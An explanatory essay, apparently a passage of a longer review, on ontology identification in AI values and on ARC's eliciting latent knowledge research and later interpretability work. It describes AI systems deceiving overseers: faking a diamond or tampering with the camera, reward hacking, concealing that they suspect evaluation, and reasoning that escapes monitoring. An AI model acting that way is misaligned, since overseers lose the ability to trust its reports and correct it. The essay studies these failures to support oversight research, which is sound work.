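Sometimes the new theory shows that the valued thing never existed. Before physicists understood heat as motion, many believed it was a fluid called caloric. Suppose people had come to believe explicitly that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learned that caloric doesn't exist, they could give up on warmth, or look for whatever most resembles caloric, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky prefers to return to how people felt about warmth before they held that belief, and to connect that feeling with the new physics.

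Yudkowsky treats divine command theory, the view that goodness is whatever God wants, the same way. Someone who held this view and stopped believing in God could despair, or look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that. He expects that most people in this position would rather return to the moral feelings that led them to the theory.

This option isn't available to everyone. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with an instinct to obey an all-knowing Hive Queen, who then discover that she doesn't know everything. Their instinct never rested on a mistaken argument, so they have nothing earlier to go back to. They might decide that a queen who knows a lot is good enough, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. (They might also just ask her.)

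Going back to before the mistake is not always wise, either. In one invented example, Alice believes in private property for reasons that include no false facts, then worries about whether anyone can own atoms, because her body keeps exchanging them with the air. She can reasonably keep her theory and apply it to atoms. Many people also came to believe that everyone has equal rights because they believed God created all souls equal. If they went back to before that mistake, they might lose a conclusion they would now hate to give up. Yudkowsky also argues the opposite case for the sake of argument. If most explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil, preserving all of them would be no better. He leaves open where to draw the line.

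The difficulty is more basic for an artificial agent, because going back requires some record of what people cared about before they had the theory. An agent programmed only to "maximise caloric" has no such record. It can only stop caring or find a substitute, and de Blanc's formula would always find a substitute, however bad. Arbital introduces extrapolated volition, the theory that people should get what they would want if they knew all the facts, by asking whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when you know there is none in the refrigerator. Heat needs no substitute, because it still exists under the new theory. Caloric never existed, so whether a substitute is welcome depends on why people wanted caloric, just as whether lemonade is welcome depends on why the person wanted juice.

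### Redefinitions that decide what matters

Even a straightforward reduction can force new decisions. Someone who knows about atoms but not their parts has no reason to ask how many neutrons a carbon atom contains. A diamond maximizer that learns nuclear physics finds that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so it must decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond accepts any number of neutrons, but he already knew about isotopes when he wrote it.

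*Ontology identification problem* compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a creature that has only some of those parts. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than people and no recursive language (the ability to nest phrases inside phrases), but they have empathy and can work out means to an end. Even if scientists settled every fact of this sort, people would still disagree about how much a chimpanzee matters, and anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would have taken a side in that disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

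So an engineer who treats rebinding as purely technical may settle moral questions by accident. One way to limit the damage is to handle the clear cases separately. A formula might first redefine carbon for a world where all carbon is carbon-12, and a second procedure could then look for borderline cases and refer them to people.

### Crises in human beings

The default norm depends on an acceptable translation existing, and Wei Dai is not sure that one does. Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets, and its utility function takes such objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

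Dai observes that people also think in terms of a self, other people and inert matter, none of which physics treats as basic. A selfish person can give special treatment to whatever is labelled "self" in their mental model, but an AI that modelled only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. Pain raises the same problem, because people ordinarily think of it as belonging to a person, and nobody can define it as a pattern of particles.

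People avoid crashing because they have never replaced their everyday model of the world with physics. They consult physics only for particular problems, so they never have to say which particles constitute suffering. Dai calls this clever but doubts it would keep working if people had vast numbers of copies or merged into group minds with no clear boundaries.

LessWrong's wiki page *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thinks this is a mild case at most, because the person still believes in selves, other people and matter, and has only changed the number of gods to zero. A commenter replied that the change could be enormous for someone who ranked God's displeasure above every other consideration, because the things they had always ignored when they conflicted with it would now be all that mattered. Few believers seem to have such strict values, since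 many regularly do things they think God forbids.

Dai's main challenge to Yudkowsky is that there may be no good solution. Many people dislike arbitrary moral rules, so they will want a principled way to translate their values. But evolution put the human world-model together piecemeal, and that model may have too little order for any principled translation to exist. Some existential despair would then be justified. Another commenter thought there were instead too many possible translations and too few requirements to choose between them. Both can be true, because someone who hates arbitrariness can't accept many possible translations with no principled way to choose one. The heat example gives little support to Dai's pessimism. The relativity and chimpanzee examples give it more, since in both cases a person could know all the facts, accept Yudkowsky's norm, and still not know what to value.

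A third commenter suggested that no translation is necessary. The world determines a person's everyday picture of it, and the picture determines what the person values, so combining the two steps applies human values directly to the physical world. This defines a value for any state of the world that people can perceive and think about. But it gives a convincing fake the same value as the real thing, because both produce the same picture. An agent with this goal would have the same reason to deceive people that a reward maximiser has to put a photograph in front of its camera.

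### A norm without a procedure

The rule "If X turns out to consist of Y, value Y as you valued X" applies only after somebody has established that X consists of Y, so it is not an algorithm. Physicists took many years to establish what heat consists of. An AI that has just replaced its world-model would have to work out the equivalent alone, by finding the structure in the new model that makes up what its designers meant by "carbon". AIXI-atomic couldn't do this, because none of its hypotheses contains carbon made of smaller parts.

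One procedure may not work for every case. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification" refers to many problems of varying difficulty. Some changes only add detail, as when atoms turn out to have nuclei. In others, different arrangements of parts can produce the same higher-level thing, or the old and new descriptions can't be compared in common terms. Problems can also come from the agent's physical or social surroundings. Yudkowsky's norm works best for changes that only add detail.

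An uncertain agent could ask its programmers what "diamond" means, and for borderline cases it probably should. But it first has to be able to identify them. If it defines "programmer" in terms of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it will have to redefine "programmer" in terms of those fields before it can ask.

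## How can a human concept be found inside a model that an AI has learned?

Before an agent can value diamonds made of quarks, it has to find the diamonds in its new model. Arbital's article on the problem suggests several ways to do this. The first is to have the agent consider only hypotheses in a form that its designers know how to search, unlike AIXI, which accepts any program that predicts its sensor data.

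One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that change over time, with arrows showing which variables influence which. These networks can imitate any computer with a fixed amount of memory, so the agent would lose little predictive power by using one. Because the arrows represent causes, a goal could refer to whatever causes a picture of a diamond. But the simplest network that fits the data might just simulate some other program, much as AIXI-atomic came to believe in a giant computer, and that program's contents would be as unreadable as before.

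If people can read the model, a program could search it for anything that fits a description of diamond. It might look for objects made of three kinds of parts, six of each (protons, neutrons and electrons), where each object shares electrons with four others like it, arranged in a tetrahedron. The designers wouldn't need to know where the model represents diamonds, and could run the search again whenever the model changed. They would still have to guess how each new model represents carbon, and a search for exactly six neutrons would miss the heavier isotopes.

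Alternatively, designers could show the agent pictures of diamonds and define "diamond" as whatever caused the pictures. But every picture has a chain of causes, including the light, the camera and the photographer, and the definition has to pick out one of them. Paul Christiano also noticed that an agent clever enough to think about distant superintelligences must allow that one of them may be simulating many agents just like it. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be that superintelligence, which could make "diamond" refer to anything it liked.

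Both methods may turn up several candidates. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant, instead of dividing its efforts among the candidates. The programmers could also inspect the model themselves and point out the diamonds, but they might have to do this again every time the model changes.

### Is this the right way to divide up the work?

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, considered how ontology identification would fit into value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. If a person miscalculates because they don't know quantum physics, an AI that assumes everyone reasons with its own world-model must conclude that the person wanted the wrong result, or else needs a very elaborate theory of human error. Under Taylor's plan, the AI would therefore infer the person's ontology along with their utility function, then use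 a map like de Blanc's φ to translate that utility function into its own model. Taylor thought the map would have to be extremely powerful and reliable, and was pessimistic about the plan.

Christiano objected to treating the map as a separate problem. He didn't see how anyone could infer people's goals, even under ideal conditions, without dealing with differences in ontology along the way. He also didn't see how solving ontology identification first would help. Taylor replied that solving even an easy version of ontology identification would be useful for a machine with a concrete physical task, and that there were few promising direct approaches to goal inference. Still, the exchange moved Taylor towards methods that avoid ontology identification.

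Christiano and Taylor also disagreed about how useful a model with several levels of description would be. Christiano pointed out that facts about his dog may follow from physical facts and the laws of physics, but that nobody thinks about a dog that way. He expected much of human knowledge to be more than a coarse summary of physics. Taylor thought a few researchers might produce something useful for diamonds within a few years.

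Christiano later made the problem central to his research. He had been looking for ways to learn what a trained agent knows without having to trust it, and found that people couldn't use its knowledge if they didn't understand the terms of its model.

### The diamond in the vault

In the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but can't follow the AI's more complicated plans. A trained network called the predictor uses recent footage and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the best expected rating. That plan may protect the diamond, but it may also replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with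 the camera.

If the predictor correctly predicts a normal picture after a theft, its calculations must have accounted for the theft somewhere. The builders therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases people can't judge.

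To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. The people's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network has a variable for what is at each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches those points for the diamond and reports its location in the people's terms. Another, the human simulator, takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and reports that.

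In the training cases people can always tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers. They differ only when the video is misleading, and then nobody can supply the correct label. Any labelling mistake favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake and so fits the data better. De Blanc's formula has the same bias towards what the sensors show.

### Better training data

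Christiano and colleagues test each idea with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which it fails. The researchers insist that a method work even in the worst case because one that works on today's systems could stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

The builder first asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates the observers will get some of these cases wrong. But because the operator's tricks all come from human knowledge, a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, one who thinks of every trick a person could think of, would get every case right. That reporter would still miss a plan that relied on physics nobody knows.

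Next, the builder has AI assistants help people learn more science. The breaker answers that training a network to make predictions may take far fewer resources than finding explanations people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. With any fixed amount of resources, the predictor could then contain knowledge that people have not had time to learn.

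Finally, people could adopt the best predictive model that training can find. The builder hopes that this model will add, say, the behaviour of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. The breaker describes a world in which the best model has no node for either, which is called an ontology mismatch. People who switched to this model could predict the video very well but could no longer use the model to say where the diamond was, so they couldn't label any training data.

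Christiano and colleagues compare finding a human concept in a learned model to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our own universe. Working out the code from inside the simulation might take tens of thousands of years. People who had the code could watch it run, and the link between its contents and everyday objects might seem obvious once found. Christiano and colleagues still want to know what makes a link correct, because a human simulator would also look right to the people checking it.

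They worry more about messy models whose contents people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all than about changes in fundamental physics, the usual example since de Blanc. They don't expect the mismatch to come from physics, because physicists are good at tracking how new structures give rise to old ones, which should make such a change relatively easy to translate.

### Penalising the human simulator

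When both reporters fit the training data equally well, training could still favour one because of how it works. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only rules for locating human concepts in the predictor. A penalty on complexity therefore seems to favour the translator.

This advantage disappears as the predictor grows. Suppose describing the human model takes a billion bits, and the translator needs one bit for every thousand variables in the predictor. With 10¹¹ variables, the translator takes 100 million bits, so it is shorter than the human simulator. With 10¹³, it takes ten billion bits and is longer, since the human simulator is no larger than before. Asking only about diamonds doesn't solve the problem, because locating even one concept in a large enough model can take a very long rule.

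A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already done the difficult reasoning, so the translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to reason through the human model for each question. But looking something up in a model with 10¹³ variables may involve a great many of them, and the time this takes also grows with the predictor. The human simulator's computing time stays the same as long as the training cases are fairly easy to reason about, so the penalty could end up favoring it. Harder cases don't necessarily help. The human simulator couldn't decode an encrypted message, but the predictor probably couldn't either, so the translator would have nothing to look up. Christiano and colleagues are less sure of this counterexample than of the others, and think someone might design training cases that only the translator can answer with little computation.

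Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, whereas the human simulator has to wait for the finished picture. But the predictor can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what happens to the diamond. If a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, the human simulator can already tell that nobody will notice a theft, and answer that the diamond is safe.

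If they had to make a system safe at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan that even one reporter flagged. This works only if at least one reporter detects the problem.

### How ELK differs from ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues say that MIRI's researchers worked on the problem long before they did, and that de Blanc's paper is the first write-up of it they know of. They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification", but chose a new name after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, partly because it would mean more to people who work on machine learning. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the report, announced it in *ARC's first technical report* and described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and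 a human's.

ELK differs from earlier work mainly in being "narrow". It covers only questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew the facts, while earlier writers also wanted a translation that could handle borderline cases and very unfamiliar futures. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI should normally say yes, but it should say no if someone has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike. ELK doesn't require the AI to decide how many parts one can replace before a chair becomes a different chair.

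Concepts based on a false theory also fall outside the narrow problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. The researchers would like the AI to say that miasma is present when guests at a party infect one another, and absent when someone poisons them all. But they regard such cases as a matter for philosophy.

They think narrow answers may be enough for safety. If people can find out whether a plan keeps them alive and in charge of their own lives, they can leave harder questions about value to their future selves. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

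The other difference is that ELK concerns a network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors, rather than an agent that replaces one model with another. Christiano and colleagues consider this mostly a change of framing. It does add a difficulty, because a trained predictor may contain learning or goal-directed processes of its own that may not resemble a world-model. They were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent of ELK's remaining difficulty or only 5 per cent.

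### Could one solution extend itself to every case?

Some researchers who answered ARC's request for comments doubted that anyone could automate ontology identification safely. They considered a method that takes a predictor and a set of easy, labelled cases, and produces a reporter. The reporter must never output yes when the true answer is no, and must output yes in at least one case outside the easy set. Since every yes is correct, people can add the new case to the easy set and repeat this with another predictor. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when no cases remain.

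Some of the remaining cases would strain the concept itself. For example, surgery might turn a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would look healthy, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Nobody would mind if the same thing happened to a diamond. A system has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to recognize that the mirrored dog shouldn't count as "healthy", while the mirrored diamond can still count as "in the vault". The training data contained only answers to factual questions, so the researchers asked where the system could have learned this. They concluded, without proof, that the method was probably impossible.

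One commenter replied that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, and the AI could stick to plans that get a clear yes. Another observed that the argument begins with cases that have objective answers and ends with cases that may have none. The researchers also acknowledged a gap in the repetition step. If there are infinitely many cases, the easy set can keep growing without ever including them all. For example, adding a quarter of the hard cases, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on never covers more than half of them.

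The researchers answered that recognising an ambiguous case already requires knowing people's values. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing odd about the dog. This is a serious problem for a system that has to judge the dog's health unaided. It matters less for ELK, because the question "Will the dog be able to eat?" has a clear answer, although people would have to think of asking it.

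### From reporters to explanations

The Alignment Research Center has since moved away from designing reporters. According to its website, it now looks for formal explanations of how neural networks produce their outputs, which it considers the most promising approach to the agenda in its ELK report.

An appendix to that report shows the connection. People expect a diamond that is in the vault now to be there a minute later, and both reporters will usually give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator does so because the predictor's model links the two moments, while the human simulator chooses answers that people will find consistent. Someone who could explain why the answers fit together might therefore be able to tell the reporters apart even when their answers were identical. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were more excited about this approach than any other, but couldn't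 say exactly what a "reason" was.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to make the idea precise, which led it to a much simpler task: estimating a network's average output. One way to do this is to run the network on many random inputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that an algorithm that analyses the network's structure can always do at least as well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits this principle, and ideas like it, with producing many concrete problems to work on. ARC has been studying the principle in simple networks with random weights, and has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for them. But these networks have learned nothing, so they contain no concept of diamond to find.

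Christiano has returned to lead ARC and explains its plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. He notes that anyone can now measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

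Another difficulty, raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that a method with limited capacity will concentrate on whatever makes a model perform well. It may therefore leave out a hidden plan to deceive people, because such a plan contributes nothing to performance in training. A commenter who had rejoined ARC wrote in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

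### Reading large networks

Some concepts in large language models have turned out to be surprisingly easy to read. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It measures how small changes in a layer's activity affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in a text. The new version groups similar activity together and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one. It still needs only one linear map per layer, which is a very simple translation, so the translator doesn't need to be enormous, at least for these concepts.

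*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, that detect this signal in real time. A probe is close to what Christiano and colleagues meant by a reporter.

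Probes test for concepts their designers chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried a more open-ended method on Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. This round trip is similar to de Blanc's φ and φ⁻¹, except that the middle stage is ordinary language.

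When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and didn't say so. The method has an advantage over training on human answers, because a description that left out the model's knowledge would make the activity harder to reconstruct. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle use a phrase differently from how a reader would understand it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

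Some researchers now doubt that large networks use concepts alien to humans. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers once found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, which Cammarata blames on weak tools and flaws in the network's design. He finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. If this holds generally, the messy mismatch that worried Christiano and colleagues may be rare. Cammarata's finding is consistent with Christiano's remark about GPT-5.6, since one can know what each neuron responds to and still be unable to predict what trillions of parameters will do together.

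These results make the original problem look easier for systems that learn from human language. Such a system is likely to represent diamonds, because people write about them, but it is also likely to represent what people believe about diamonds. A probe trained on cases where people are right could detect either representation, which is the same problem as distinguishing the direct translator from the human simulator. Researchers could check whether Claude suspected a test because they had set up the test themselves. They can't do the same check when a model has information that no person can verify.

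The largest teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be its main defence.

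Lindsey also explains that such tools are increasingly needed because developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
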